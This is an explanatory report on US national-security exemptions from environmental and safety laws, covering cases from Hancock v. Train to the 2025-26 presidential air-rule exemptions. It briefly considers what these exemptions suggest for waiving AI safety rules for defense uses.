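# National-security exemptions from safety and environmental law, and what they suggest for AI

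## What a national-security exemption is

A national-security exemption is any legal means of excusing an activity from a safety or environmental rule because of the activity's defense or security purpose. Governments control dangerous work in civilian industry with permits, exposure limits, inspections and fines. Armed forces and the agencies that supply them do much of the same work, such as burning waste, flying aircraft, running reactors and storing explosives. The US Congress wrote an exemption into the Clean Air Act in 1970 and included similar ones in later pollution laws. Such exemptions are now relevant to artificial intelligence because legislators are writing safety rules for systems that companies sell to both civilians and armies.

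Two sites in Louisiana illustrate how civilian and military facilities can be treated differently. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned the open burning and open detonation of hazardous waste, which send emissions straight into the air. According to EPA's *Revisions to Standards for the Open Burning / Open Detonation of Waste Explosives*, the agency made one exception, for waste explosives "which cannot safely be disposed of through other modes of treatment", and did not intend it to last indefinitely. The company Clean Harbors burned explosives near the small town of Colfax. An EPA permit list shows the same type of open-burning permit for Clean Harbors and the Army's Fort Polk. Some of the waste at both sites was military. ProPublica's *One Year, One Facility, 1.7 Million Pounds of Hazardous Waste Burned* found that Clean Harbors's deliveries in 2015 included waste from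 the US military and unexploded fireworks from Disney.

In June 2023 the state regulator changed Clean Harbors' permit. The plant had to stop open burning by the end of the year and could continue only with a closed system that filtered the smoke, according to LSU Superfund Research Program's *LSU SRP Continues to Work with Community on Air Quality and Health* (2023). The change applied only to the private plant. The company contested it, and litigation over the permits was still before a Louisiana appeals court in 2025, according to McCastlain, writing for a law firm. A 2016 bill would have made the distinction between private and military burning explicit by banning open burning in Louisiana except by the military and the state police, according to CSWAB's *renewed permit for burning hazardous waste questioned*. The bill narrowly cleared a House committee but never became law.

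The news site FairWarning described the 1980 exception as one for the military and the Department of Energy, and said private industry had long since been forced to give up the practice. But the text of the rule contains no military exemption. The exception depends on the kind of waste, whoever holds it, and the commercial plant at Colfax operated for nearly 40 years. Still, Colfax was the last commercial site of its kind in the country, and most of the 61 or more active sites that ProPublica counted belonged to the Defense Department or its contractors, which did not publicly report what they burned.

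### Sovereign immunity and *Hancock v. Train*

A private firm must obey any valid law that covers it, but under the doctrine of sovereign immunity, others can regulate or sue the federal government only where Congress has clearly consented. One basis for the doctrine is the Constitution, which makes federal law supreme and so keeps states from controlling federal operations. The other is an old rule of interpretation under which courts assume that a generally worded law does not affect the government's own rights unless Congress clearly provided otherwise. So even a federal statute about "any person" who pollutes might not apply to a federal agency.

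The leading application to pollution is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hancock v. Train* (1976). Congress had first asked federal agencies to cooperate on air pollution in 1959. By 1970 it had concluded that this had not worked, and a Senate committee called the agencies "notoriously laggard". Section 118 of the Clean Air Act therefore ordered them to comply with federal, state and local "requirements respecting control and abatement of air pollution" to the same extent as anyone else. Kentucky's clean-air plan required a state permit to run any source of air pollution, and in 1972 the state asked federal sites to apply. The sites included Fort Knox and Fort Campbell, two power plants of the Tennessee Valley Authority (a federal electricity producer) and the Atomic Energy Commission's uranium enrichment plant at Paducah. The agencies offered the data the application form called for but refused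 to file the form. Fort Campbell's officials replied that Army regulations did not allow them to apply.

Kentucky sued and lost at every level. The appeals court held that sovereign immunity barred the suit against most of the federal defendants (Environmental Law Reporter, 1974), and seven of the nine Supreme Court justices then sided with the agencies. All parties agreed that federal sites had to meet Kentucky's emission limits and timetables. They disagreed about whether the sites also needed state permits. A plant without a permit had to shut even if it met every limit, so a state official could in effect veto a federal activity. The Court required "clear and unambiguous" consent to give states that power, and it held that the word "requirements" was not clear enough. Kentucky had argued that a duty was meaningless if the state had no administrative means of enforcing it. The Court answered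 that the state could still sue over a breach of an emission limit, though it conceded that it was not persuaded states could enforce the limits as well without permits. *Other End-of-Term Supreme Court Decisions* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1976) notes that the Court reached the same result for water pollution on the same day.

So the Army had to keep its smoke within Kentucky's limits, but Kentucky lost its ordinary means of checking compliance. The justices pointed out that Congress could change this by amending the act, and Congress did. The Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions for Military Activities in Federal Environmental Laws* (2002) found that the main air, water and hazardous-waste laws now bound federal agencies to both substantive and procedural requirements, including permits. Lawyers call Congress's consent to be bound in this way a waiver of sovereign immunity. It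 is the opposite of an ordinary waiver, which releases a particular activity from a rule, usually for a limited time.

### Five routes out of a rule

Congress kept some exemptions when it consented, and others exist outside the pollution laws. The simplest kind is a scope exclusion, a clause that leaves defense activities out of a law, so nobody has to request an exemption or give reasons for it. For instance, military tactical vehicles are exempt from the emission inspection programs that apply to other vehicles, and the Louisiana bill of 2016 would have created an exclusion for military burning.

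Under self-regulation, the agency that runs a hazardous activity also sets and enforces its safety rules. Those rules may be strict, but there is no external regulator, meaning a body independent of the operator with power to set rules, inspect and penalize. The standard American example is nuclear. The Department of Energy's *Atomic Energy Act and Related Legislation* explains that the department can set radiation protection standards for itself and its contractors, and that the Atomic Energy Act excludes defense production facilities from licensing. Commercial nuclear firms answer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress created in 1974 when it separated licensing from the development of nuclear energy.

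A waiver needs a decision by the president or an agency. Under the Clean Air Act, the president may exempt a federal source of pollution for up to a year at a time after determining that this is in the "paramount interest of the United States". The 1970 version also required a yearly report to Congress giving the reason for each exemption, so a waiver of this kind leaves a written record.

A fourth route to an exemption is a security finding, an official's formal statement that national security requires one. Some laws make this finding binding on others, which leaves them little to decide. Under the Endangered Species Act, a committee of senior officials normally weighs alternatives and benefits before it exempts a project. But if the Secretary of Defense finds an exemption necessary for national security, the committee "shall grant" it. The Secretary made such a finding in March 2026 for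 civilian oil and gas operations in the Gulf of Mexico. The Federal Register's *Endangered Species Committee* (2026) records that the committee voted unanimously for the exemption 18 days later and concluded that its usual standards did not apply. This was the first exemption under the act on security grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee ("God Squad") Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026).

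Finally, a rule can stay in force but go unapplied because of non-enforcement or secrecy. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions, and courts have refused to read a general defense exemption into it. Yet the Congressional Research Service cites a 1971 case in which a federal appeals court, for reasons of national security and foreign policy, declined to stop an underground nuclear test despite serious questions about whether the study was adequate. It also cites a 1981 Supreme Court case under which classifying documents can keep courts from reviewing whether the agency behind a defense project complied at all.

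### The case for and against

Defenders of exemptions often begin with urgency, and an episode in Iowa in November 2026 is close to the strongest example of that argument. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's *Iowa Environmental Council, et al v. EPA, et al* (2026) sets out the facts. The Army had stored 68 drums of lead azide, an explosive used in detonators, at an ammunition plant for over two decades. In March it determined that the material had recrystallized and become unstable. On November 13 EPA issued an emergency permit to detonate the drums in place. Two days later the Army announced a detonation for November 20 and warned neighbors about lead dust. Two environmental groups sued, objecting to the plume and to less than a week's notice, and the court paused the permit while it considered their motion.

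EPA's *Respondents' Opposition to Petitioners' Emergency Motion for Stay* (2026) argued that the real choice was between a planned detonation, with monitoring and cleanup, and an accidental one with neither. It added that the Army needed no permit in an emergency. The regulation it relied on lifts both the permit requirement and the substantive standards once an explosives specialist identifies an immediate threat. It applies to other explosives as well as military munitions. The court let the permit stand, and the Army detonated the drums on November 25. MPR News' *Lead azide detonation in Iowa shows no toxic plume* (2026) reported that an academic team's tests then found no toxic plume, matching EPA's earlier findings. That result supports the government's technical judgment, but the complaint about notice is still valid because the Army had known of the danger since March.

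Secrecy is a second reason, because a public permit file or impact study may reveal what a site makes, or how much. A third is that rules for civilian machines may fit military equipment badly, since a warship or combat aircraft has no close civilian counterpart. The air and water laws have separate exemptions for property that is "uniquely military". Another argument is that assessing readiness, the ability of forces to train, deploy and fight as planned, takes military judgment, and that regulators and judges are poorly placed to do it. Officials can apply this argument broadly. In the Gulf case, the Secretary reasoned that lawsuits over endangered species threatened to halt oil production, which would disrupt military operations and readiness and benefit Iran and Russia. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could consider defining "national security" for such cases.

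Opponents reply that an activity's purpose doesn't make its by-products less harmful to workers and neighbors. Jennifer Richmond-Bryant, who led the Louisiana State University team's research at Colfax, said that the people beside the plant had "suffered enormously" from repeated exposure to chemicals in munitions and other wastes. That plant was private, but burning the same wastes at a military site would release the same chemicals.

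Another objection is that there is no outside check, since the official who wants the exemption may also be the one who decides whether it is justified. After the Gulf decision, a federal judge dismissed as moot a pending challenge to the government's 2025 analysis of the drilling (Farah, 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*). The committee accepts in its order that anyone may seek review of the exemption in a federal appeals court, but it is less clear what the court could review. The government may argue that the committee had no discretion to decide otherwise, as the administrative law blog Notice & Comment pointed out. Opponents have also challenged the Secretary's finding as arbitrary.

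The last common objection is that an exemption can put off spending without removing the contamination, so somebody pays later, as at Hanford, the former plutonium production site in Washington State. Congress seems to have expected that presidents would be tempted to use exemptions this way. The 1970 act barred the president from exempting a polluter for lack of funds unless the president had specifically requested the money and Congress had failed to provide it.

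### Capability penalties

Most of the rules described so far take money or time to follow. A closed burner costs more than an open pit, but the shells that the Army keeps work as well as before. Some safety measures for AI make the product perform worse. A capability penalty is the loss of useful performance that a safety measure imposes on an AI system. For example, if a developer trains a model to refuse help with breaking into computer networks, the refusal hinders criminals but also makes the model less useful to a military cyber unit. A larger budget can cover an ordinary compliance cost, but it can't restore the lost performance.

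The distinction is not sharp. Many AI safety measures reduce a model's capability little or not at all. A duty to report incidents takes staff time but does not change the model, and testing that catches errors may improve it. Older law can also affect capability. A noise limit that reduced the thrust of a fighter's engine would weaken the aircraft, which may be one reason why military equipment has exemptions separate from those for military sites. Many AI models are also dual-use, meaning that the same product serves civilian and military purposes. A developer that puts a safeguard into such a model must either impose it on defense customers or maintain a second version without it.

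We want to know whether governments would waive safety rules for defense uses when those rules make AI systems less capable. Legal texts show what officials are allowed to do, but little about how often they do it. Records of past exemptions help show how often, but they undercount, because there is no decision to record when a law excludes defense uses from its scope or when officials quietly don't enforce it. A government whose laws have broad exclusions may hardly ever need a waiver.

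Institutional history can show how an exemption arose and whether it outlasted the emergency behind it. The richest American case is the nuclear weapons complex, the government sites and contractors that make nuclear weapons and their materials, though it is a single, unusually secretive industry. Contamination measurements show the size of a harm but do not prove that the exemption caused it. Accident investigations provide better evidence of causes, but not every accident is investigated. Audits can test the claim that civilian rules damage readiness if the armed forces recorded the training or equipment they lost. Only the current disputes between AI developers and governments bear directly on capability penalties, and there have been few so far, all recent.

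## What US statutes allow the government to waive

The Congressional Research Service noted in 2002 that the exemption clauses in the main US pollution laws are much alike because Congress patterned them on one another, starting with the Clean Air Act. The clause in the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), the main hazardous-waste law, is typical.

Section 6001 of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act requires federal agencies to follow the same waste rules as anyone else. Congress strengthened this duty in 1992 by expressly waiving the government's immunity from fines. Individual officials can face criminal penalties, but their agencies cannot.

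The exemption is four sentences long and follows the Clean Air Act's terms on "paramount interest", yearly renewal, reports to Congress and lack of money. It can cover any waste facility of an executive-branch agency. The clause doesn't mention defense, so a civilian agency's site could qualify, just as an Army base could.

The table compares this clause with eight others. The reporting column gives the duty as Congress enacted it.

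| Clause and what it covers | Who decides | Test | Time limit | Report to Congress | Is lack of money an excuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act 118(b): federal sources of air pollution | President | "Paramount interest" | 1 year, renewable | Each January | Only if Congress failed to fund a specific request |
| Clean Air Act 112(i)(4): hazardous air pollutants from any stationary source, federal or private | President | Technology is unavailable, and exemption is in "national security interests" | 2 years, renewable | For each exemption | Not mentioned |
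| Clean Water Act 313: federal sources of water pollution | President | "Paramount interest" | 1 year, renewable | Each January | Only if Congress failed to fund a specific request |
| RCRA 6001: federal waste facilities | President | "Paramount interest" | 1 year, renewable | Each January | Only if Congress failed to fund a specific request |
| Safe Drinking Water Act 1447: federal facilities that affect drinking water | President | "Paramount interest" | 1 year, renewable | Each January | Only if Congress failed to fund a specific request |
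| Noise Control Act 4: federal activities and facilities that make noise | President | "Paramount interest" | 1 year, renewable | Each January | Only if Congress failed to fund a specific request |
| Superfund 120(j): cleanup at a named Defense or Energy Department site | President | Necessary to protect "national security interests" at that site | 1 year, renewable | Within 30 days of each exemption | Only if Congress failed to fund a specific request |
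| Endangered Species Act 7(j): anything a federal agency does, funds or authorizes | Secretary of Defense makes the finding; a committee must then grant the exemption | "Necessary for reasons of national security" | None in the clause | None in the clause | Not mentioned |
| Marine Mammal Protection Act 101(f): Defense Department actions | Secretary of Defense, after conferring with the Secretary of Commerce, the Interior or both | "Necessary for national defense" | 2 years, renewable | Within 30 days, to the armed services committees | Not mentioned |

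### What the tests leave open

None of these statutes gives criteria for deciding whether an activity meets the test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions from Environmental Law for the Department of Defense (DOD)* (2008). The president alone judges whether an activity is of "paramount interest", and that judgment is hard to challenge in court. People who sue over federal decisions usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, but the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the president is not an "agency" under that act.

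"National security" is not necessarily a stricter test, though it is fairly strict in Superfund, the law on cleaning up contaminated sites. The U.S. Code's *Federal facilities* requires a president's exemption order to concern a specified site and protect security interests there, so one order cannot excuse the whole nuclear weapons complex. Congress also declared that the cleanup should still proceed "as expeditiously as practicable". But the order can lift the site's duties under a 1986 law that requires facilities to tell their neighbors about hazardous chemicals.

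In 1996, according to the U.S. Code, Congress replaced the Safe Drinking Water Act's waiver for cases "necessary in interest of national security" with the standard clause. The new test is wider, since the president no longer needs a security reason. But the clause has a one-year limit, and Congress also gave EPA a new power to fine federal agencies up to $25,000 a day for each violation.

Under section 118(b) of the Clean Air Act, the president cannot exempt a federal source from the air standards for new plants. The Clean Water Act likewise bars exemptions from its standards for new sources and for toxic discharges. Congress was apparently willing to let an old base exceed an ordinary limit for a time, but not to let agencies build new plants that violate the standards or release toxic pollutants above the legal limits.

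Under six of the nine clauses, an agency must ask Congress for funds before it can cite a lack of money as grounds for an exemption. This shows the people who set the budget what compliance would cost. But the rule applies only to the reason the president gives, so a president who cites readiness does not have to show that cost played no part.

The hazardous-air clause has no such rule, and EPA's *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information* confirms that any stationary source, including a private plant, can seek an exemption under it. The president must determine that the technology to meet the standard is unavailable and that an exemption serves national security. The meaning of "available" is open to argument. FMMI, a company seeking an exemption, contended that a technology is not available if it is "radically cost-ineffective", and that no court it knew of had meaningfully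 interpreted the word. FMMI has an interest in that reading, but if it prevailed, a private plant could cite expense as a reason for exemption under the hazardous-air clause, which an Army base generally cannot do under the other pollution clauses.

FMMI also argued that Congress meant to check the president through its own oversight, because the president must report each exemption to it. That check is weaker than it appears, because a 1995 law ended many regular reports to Congress, including the RCRA report due each January on exempted waste sites, which lapsed on May 15, 2000. The 1995 law covered periodic reports, so the Superfund notice, due within 30 days of an order, appears to still be required. The drinking-water report probably is too, since Congress enacted it in its present form in 1996.

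The Toxic Substances Control Act, which regulates industrial chemicals, allows even more secrecy. The U.S. Code's *National defense waiver* requires EPA to waive any part of the act if the president requests it and determines that national defense requires it. EPA keeps a written record, which a judge may inspect privately if it is relevant to a lawsuit. EPA normally publishes a notice of the waiver too, but at the president's request it can omit the notice if publication would itself harm national defense.

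### Who has to agree

Exemptions that need the president's signature are hard for a base commander to obtain, and those under the Coastal Zone Management Act are harder still. The act requires federal activities to be consistent with state coastal plans. The president can exempt an activity only after a federal court has found that it violates the act and the Secretary of Commerce has certified that mediation is unlikely to help. A White House (2008) order exempting naval exercises that used sonar cites such a certification.

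The armed forces can get exemptions much more easily under the Marine Mammal Protection Act. The Secretary of Defense can exempt any action or category of actions by the Defense Department. The Secretary must confer with the civilian official responsible for the species but does not need that official's agreement. The U.S. Navy explained that one such exemption meant it did not have to seek permits under the act for six months.

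Under the Endangered Species Act, the Secretary of Defense can exempt other agencies and the companies they license. The ordinary route to an exemption under the U.S. Code is long. The applicant must have consulted the wildlife agencies in good faith and considered alternatives. The Secretary of the Interior or Commerce holds a formal hearing and normally sends the Endangered Species Committee a report within 140 days. At least five members, voting in person, must then agree that there is no reasonable alternative, that the project's benefits clearly outweigh those of other courses of action, and that it has regional or national significance. They must also require measures to reduce the harm.

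Under Section 7(j), a single finding can replace all of this. In *Gas, the Gulf, and the "God Squad"* (Calhoun, Bratspies and colleagues, 2026), a panel discussion among environmental lawyers, Mark Nevitt of Emory University called it a short, broad exemption of 26 words. The exemption applies "notwithstanding any other provision" of the act and leaves the committee little to decide, as in the Gulf case.

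It is less clear whether anything limits the Secretary. Nevitt noted that the act defines neither "necessary" nor "national security". One dictionary meaning of "necessary" is "indispensable", and in 1956 the Supreme Court read "national security" in a different statute as covering only activities directly related to the nation's safety. Pat Parenteau, a retired law professor who has worked on every earlier committee case, added that the clause entered the bill at the last minute in 1978. The House managers said then that it concerned interference with military readiness and operations. Legal Planet's *Judicial Review of the Hegseth Gambit* (2026) argued that Congress would hardly have written such an elaborate process into the act and then let the government opt out at will. Courts could, for instance, limit the clause to specific proposed actions.

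These arguments are serious, but they come from critics of the Gulf exemption. Judges who prioritize a statute's wording may also give little weight to a statement by a few members of Congress. The government can answer that Congress could have written "military readiness" but did not. It can also argue that the act leaves the finding to the Secretary's discretion, which would prevent courts from reviewing it. Nevitt expected that argument to fail because the Defense Department, like other agencies, is subject to the Administrative Procedure Act.

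Congress has also written exemptions that replace one duty with another. The armed forces may accidentally kill migratory birds during readiness activities if they take steps to limit significant harm to the species, and the Secretary of the Interior can suspend this permission. The Secretary can also leave military land out of a species' protected habitat after finding in writing that the base's own conservation plan benefits the species. The Congressional Research Service describes a civilian official as having a continuing role in both cases, which section 7(j) does not provide.

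### Equipment that is "uniquely military"

The clauses discussed so far mostly excuse a place or an activity. The Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act also let the president issue regulations that exempt whole classes of weapons, aircraft, vehicles and other property that are "uniquely military in nature". The test is again "paramount interest", but the one-year limit does not apply, and the president only has to reconsider the regulations every three years. A class of warship could therefore stay exempt for its whole service life, while the shipyard that repairs it would need a new exemption every year.

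Congress went further in the Noise Control Act, which lets EPA set noise limits for new products. The Act's definition of "product" excludes all aircraft, as well as military weapons and equipment designed for combat, so the Army does not need a waiver to buy a loud tank. The base where soldiers train with the tank must still obey state and local noise rules unless the president exempts it.

Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the federal government is not treated as an ordinary employer, and agencies run their own safety programs. In 1980 President Carter's Executive Order 12196 required them to follow the civilian standards, but it excluded "military personnel and uniquely military equipment, systems, and operations". Under the Labor Department's rules, this exclusion covers the design of tanks, submarines and missiles, as well as field maneuvers and military flight operations.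 It does not cover vehicle repair, construction, medical care or office work, because private industry does comparable work.

For example, the order protects a civilian mechanic who overhauls a tank engine at an Army depot, but not a soldier doing the same job at the next bench. The Army may choose to apply the same standards to both, but for the soldier this is self-regulation, and the Army could change the policy.

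EPA's engine rules contain the most product-specific exemption. Under 40 CFR 1068.225, a manufacturer can build an engine that does not meet civilian emission standards if a defense agency will own or use it in equipment with combat features, such as armor, permanently attached weapons or special stealth requirements. The manufacturer does not have to request this exemption, and it labels the engine as exempt. For other military equipment, the manufacturer must apply to EPA with a defense agency's endorsement. Neither route requires a presidential finding or a report to Congress.

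An ordinary generator that the Army buys from a commercial supplier has no combat features, so it must meet the civilian standards unless the Army endorses a request for an exemption. Under a similar rule, a general-purpose AI model sold to both hospitals and armies would not count as uniquely military, but a defense agency could still ask for a version without a required safeguard.

### One detonation, three statutes

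The differences between the clauses are clearer when several apply to the same activity. Suppose the Navy wants to destroy surplus shells by detonating them on a base's beach over 18 months. Seals rest just offshore, and endangered turtles nest in the sand.

Under RCRA the unwanted shells are hazardous waste, and the base needs a permit to detonate them. Only the president can waive that requirement. The exemption would expire after a year, so the president would have to make a new determination to cover the last six months. If the Navy wanted the exemption because it couldn't afford a closed detonation chamber, the president would first have to ask Congress for the money.

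The noise may also disturb the seals, and disturbing them requires authorization under the Marine Mammal Protection Act. The Secretary of Defense could grant an exemption for the full 18 months in one decision, after conferring with the Secretary of Commerce and without involving the president. The clause does not rule out cost as a reason, though the Secretary would still have to determine that the exemption was necessary for national defense.

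If the blasts were likely to jeopardize the turtle's survival, the Endangered Species Act would also apply. The committee would have to grant an exemption if the Secretary of Defense found it necessary for national security. Section 7(j) sets no end date, so the exemption could last beyond the 18 months if the Navy decided to continue the blasts. The Navy would need the president's approval to break the waste rules for a year, but the head of its own department could in effect release it from the duty to avoid driving a species to extinction.

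The result changes again if sailors fire the same shells at the beach for practice. Under EPA's 1997 munitions rule, a shell fired on a range becomes waste only when someone removes it from where it landed. The Navy would therefore need neither a waste permit nor a waiver, even though the explosions and residues might be the same. The seals and the turtle would have the same legal protection as before.

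A private contractor that destroyed the shells at its own plant would have fewer exemptions available. The president's exemption power under RCRA covers only executive-branch facilities, and the marine mammal clause covers only the Defense Department's actions. But the Endangered Species Act defines an agency action to include anything an agency funds or authorizes, so a Navy contract could make the plant's work eligible for an exemption under section 7(j).

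### Duties that courts cannot or will not enforce

Two Supreme Court cases from the early 1980s show that an agency may not need an exemption. *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981) concerned ammunition storage facilities that the Navy built on Oahu. They could hold nuclear weapons, but the Navy would neither confirm nor deny that it planned to keep any there. Local groups demanded an environmental impact statement under the National Environmental Policy Act. An appeals court tried to satisfy both sides by ordering a hypothetical statement, which would assess the risks of storing nuclear weapons at the site without revealing whether the Navy did so.

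The Supreme Court rejected this solution because Congress had not provided for it. The environmental act makes public disclosure subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which, as the Congressional Research Service explains, does not require agencies to release properly classified information. The justices agreed that the Navy would have to prepare a statement, if only for its own use, if it proposed to store nuclear weapons. But outsiders could not learn whether it had made such a proposal, so no court could check whether it had complied.

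*Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982) concerned Navy bombing practice on the Puerto Rican island of Vieques. Some bombs missed their targets and fell into the sea, and pilots occasionally aimed at targets in the water. Bombs count as pollutants under the Clean Water Act, and the Navy had no permit to discharge them. The trial judge found that they caused no appreciable harm to the environment, and ordered the Navy to apply for a permit but let the training continue in the meantime. The appeals court held that the Navy had to stop until it had a permit. It reasoned that the president could grant an exemption if national security required the bombing to continue.

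The Supreme Court sided with the trial judge 8–1. It held that Congress had not taken away judges' ordinary discretion to choose a remedy, and that ordering the Navy to apply for a permit could be enough to bring it into compliance. The majority thought the exemption served a different purpose, which was to let the president excuse noncompliance in extraordinary circumstances. Justice Stevens argued in dissent that Congress had already decided who could excuse a federal polluter and on what conditions, and that the Navy had not obtained an exemption.

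His objection also gives a reason not to judge these laws by their text. The Clean Water Act has one of the stricter clauses in the table, requiring a presidential determination, a one-year limit and a report to Congress. The Navy kept bombing at Vieques without a permit and met none of those conditions, so a count of presidential exemptions would not include its training there. Section 7(j) of the Endangered Species Act has the fewest conditions of the nine clauses, yet no Secretary of Defense used it between 1978 and 2026.

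## How often the waivers have been used

Few formal waivers are on public record from before 2025, and almost all covered a refugee camp, a secret air base or the Navy's sonar training. Between April 2025 and July 2026, the president exempted about 200 industrial plants from air rules. In March 2026, the Secretary of Defense used section 7(j) of the Endangered Species Act for the first time, to benefit the offshore oil industry.

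### Fort Allen and Groom Lake

An early use of the pollution clauses had little to do with defense. In October 1980 President Carter's Executive Order 12244 exempted Fort Allen, a military post in Puerto Rico, from the air, water, waste and noise laws for one year so that the government could house Cuban and Haitian refugees there. The test was "paramount interest", so Carter didn't have to give a security reason. Puerto Rico's government and local residents sued to keep the camp closed, and the first Haitians did not arrive until August 1981. President Reagan renewed the exemption that October for another year.

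The longest series of waivers covers one site, the Air Force's secret test base near Groom Lake, Nevada, known as Area 51. In 1994 former workers and the widows of two others sued, alleging that the base had burned hazardous waste in open trenches and that the smoke had made people ill. One suit accused defense officials of breaking RCRA, and the other accused EPA of failing to inspect the base. EPA then inspected it, and the trial judge held that the agency had to publish the results unless the president granted an exemption. President Clinton granted one in September 1995.

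The exemption released the base only from requirements to disclose classified information to unauthorized people, so the rules on storing and burning waste still applied. Because an exemption could last no more than one year, Clinton had to sign a new determination each year, and George W. Bush continued the practice.

The workers still lost, because the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence from a court if disclosure would endanger national security. In *Kasza v. Browner* (1998) the workers argued that Congress had replaced the privilege with the exemption clause, so that only the president could keep waste records secret, and only for a year at a time. The federal appeals court for the western states rejected this argument and held that the subject of the suit was itself a state secret. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Air Force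 had needed the president's signature to keep the EPA's findings from the public, but a department head's claim of privilege was enough to defeat the lawsuit over the burning.

### Navy sonar

The Defense Department exempted the Navy's major sonar exercises from the Marine Mammal Protection Act for six months in 2006, and again for two years from January 2007. The exercises used mid-frequency active sonar, which finds quiet submarines by sending out loud pulses of sound and picking up the echoes. The pulses can disturb whales and dolphins, and scientists have linked them to strandings. Under the two-year exemption, the Navy had to take 29 protective measures, such as switching the sonar off when a marine mammal came within 200 yards.

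The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued over 14 exercises off southern California, relying on laws the exemption did not cover, including the National Environmental Policy Act and the Coastal Zone Management Act. In January 2008 a federal judge let the exercises go ahead under six conditions. One extended the shutdown distance to 2,200 yards, and another required the Navy to reduce the sonar's power in sea conditions that help submarines hide. Within two weeks President Bush exempted the exercises from the coastal act, and a White House council approved emergency arrangements in place of the usual environmental study. The trial judge and the appeals court still upheld the conditions.

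In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008) the Supreme Court lifted the two conditions the Navy had challenged. The majority held that the lower courts had given too little weight to the Navy's need for realistic training. It did not decide whether the president's exemption or the emergency arrangements were lawful.

These waivers are the closest pre-2025 parallel to the problem of capability penalties, since sonar that must go quiet near whales is worse at finding submarines. The Navy accepted four of the judge's six conditions, including a ban on sonar within 12 miles of the coast. It challenged the other two in the Supreme Court because it thought they would spoil the training. When the two-year exemption ran out in January 2009, the Navy went back to ordinary permits.

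### Exemptions by email

The hazardous-air clause, section 112(i)(4) of the Clean Air Act, went unused for 55 years. In March 2025 EPA announced that it would reconsider several hazardous-air rules and that companies could meanwhile ask the president for exemptions. *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* (Olalde, 2026) describes the procedure, based on 3,000 pages of emails that the newsroom ProPublica obtained through records requests. Companies had until the end of the month to email their requests to EPA, which passed them to the White House. EPA said its air quality experts played no meaningful role in deciding who got an exemption.

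The president then signed seven proclamations in 2025 and added more chemical plants in July 2026.

| First proclamation | Industry | Plants exempted |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Coal-fired power | 68, later 71 (about a third of the industry) |
| July 2025 | Chemical manufacturing | 50 (about a quarter of the industry), later 70 |
| July 2025 | Commercial sterilization, mainly of medical equipment | Nearly 45% of the industry |
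| July 2025 | Processing of taconite, a low-grade iron ore | The whole industry |
| October 2025 | Copper smelting | One of the two operating smelters |
| November 2025 | Coke ovens, which bake coal for steelmaking | The whole industry (11 plants) |

Most of these plants are private. The smelter belongs to Freeport-McMoRan, whose subsidiary FMMI argued that a technology can be unavailable because it costs too much. EPA had estimated that the rules at stake would cut the cancer risk near chemical plants by up to 96% and near sterilizers by up to 92%, according to Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions* (2026), by an NRDC lawyer working on the lawsuits against the exemptions.

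### The two findings and EPA's own record

The NRDC lawyer wrote in Just Security that each proclamation is little more than a page long and states the two required findings, on technology and on national security, in almost the same words. The president determined in each that the technology "does not exist in a commercially viable form" sufficient for compliance. That wording is close to FMMI's reading of the law, since a device can work but still be too expensive to be commercially viable. The proclamations do not identify which technology is missing at which plant.

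The challengers compare these findings with the public record. Some coal plants and sterilizers had already reported emissions low enough to meet the new limits. Some of the requirements are for work practices, such as regular checks for leaks, rather than equipment. In October 2025 EPA concluded that coke ovens would not "face significant immediate compliance challenges" under their new rule, but six weeks later the president determined that the technology for that rule was not available.

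The U.S. Department of Justice replied in its *Defendants' Reply Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that the president can exempt a whole industry at once, without listing technologies, because the clause covers "any stationary source" and "any standard". It also argued that "technology" includes production processes and operating methods, as it does in another part of the act. It said that EPA's contrary findings showed at most a difference in perspective, and that Congress gave the president this power because EPA's predictions might be wrong.

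The argument about work practices is reasonable, but the one about predictions does not fit the coke ovens well, because EPA's conclusion was six weeks old and came from the president's own administration. But the department has less need to defend the facts, because its main position is that judges may not examine them.

The security finding has drawn less attention in the litigation, but it is just as weak. The proclamations' titles refer to "security" in iron ore processing, coke production and sterile medical equipment. All of these matter in a war, since armies need steel and field hospitals need clean instruments. But the same is true of most heavy industry, so a finding this general could cover almost any large plant.

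The timing of the exemptions suggests another purpose, because the administration is rewriting the chemical-plant rule while they are in force, as Gardiner (2026) reported in *A hard-won rule to cut chemical plant pollution is being unraveled*. The challengers call the exemptions an improper way to suspend a rule during reconsideration, which EPA may do for only three months. The government answers that the president's power to grant exemptions is separate and has its own two-year limit. But if EPA relaxes the rule before the two years are over, the exempted plants may never have to meet the original standard.

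### Can judges check the president's findings?

The Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to the president, so the challengers rely on *ultra vires* review, an older type of lawsuit in which a court stops an official who acts outside the powers that Congress granted. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate long shot. The U.S. Department of Justice argues that the challengers must show that the president broke a specific prohibition in the act, and have not. In its view, a court could check whether the president made the determination, kept within the two-year limit and reported to Congress, but not whether the determination was true.

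The department also argues that courts should not review the exemptions at all. The Clean Air Act specifies in detail which EPA decisions people can challenge and in which courts, and it doesn't mention presidential exemptions. Like FMMI, the department infers from the duty to report exemptions to Congress that Congress meant to supervise them itself. The challengers point to another section, on permits near federal land, in which Congress expressly barred courts from reviewing a presidential decision. They infer that Congress would have barred review here too if it had wanted to. The department answers that courts can review those permits, so Congress had to clarify that they could not review the president's part in them.

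Even a court that agreed with the challengers might have trouble finding someone to give orders to. Judges generally cannot order the president to perform or undo a discretionary act. The department says they cannot give orders to EPA either, because the exemptions take effect without any action by EPA. It accepts that someone could challenge an exemption in an appeals court if EPA took a final action that relied on it, but EPA may never take such an action if it has nothing to carry out.

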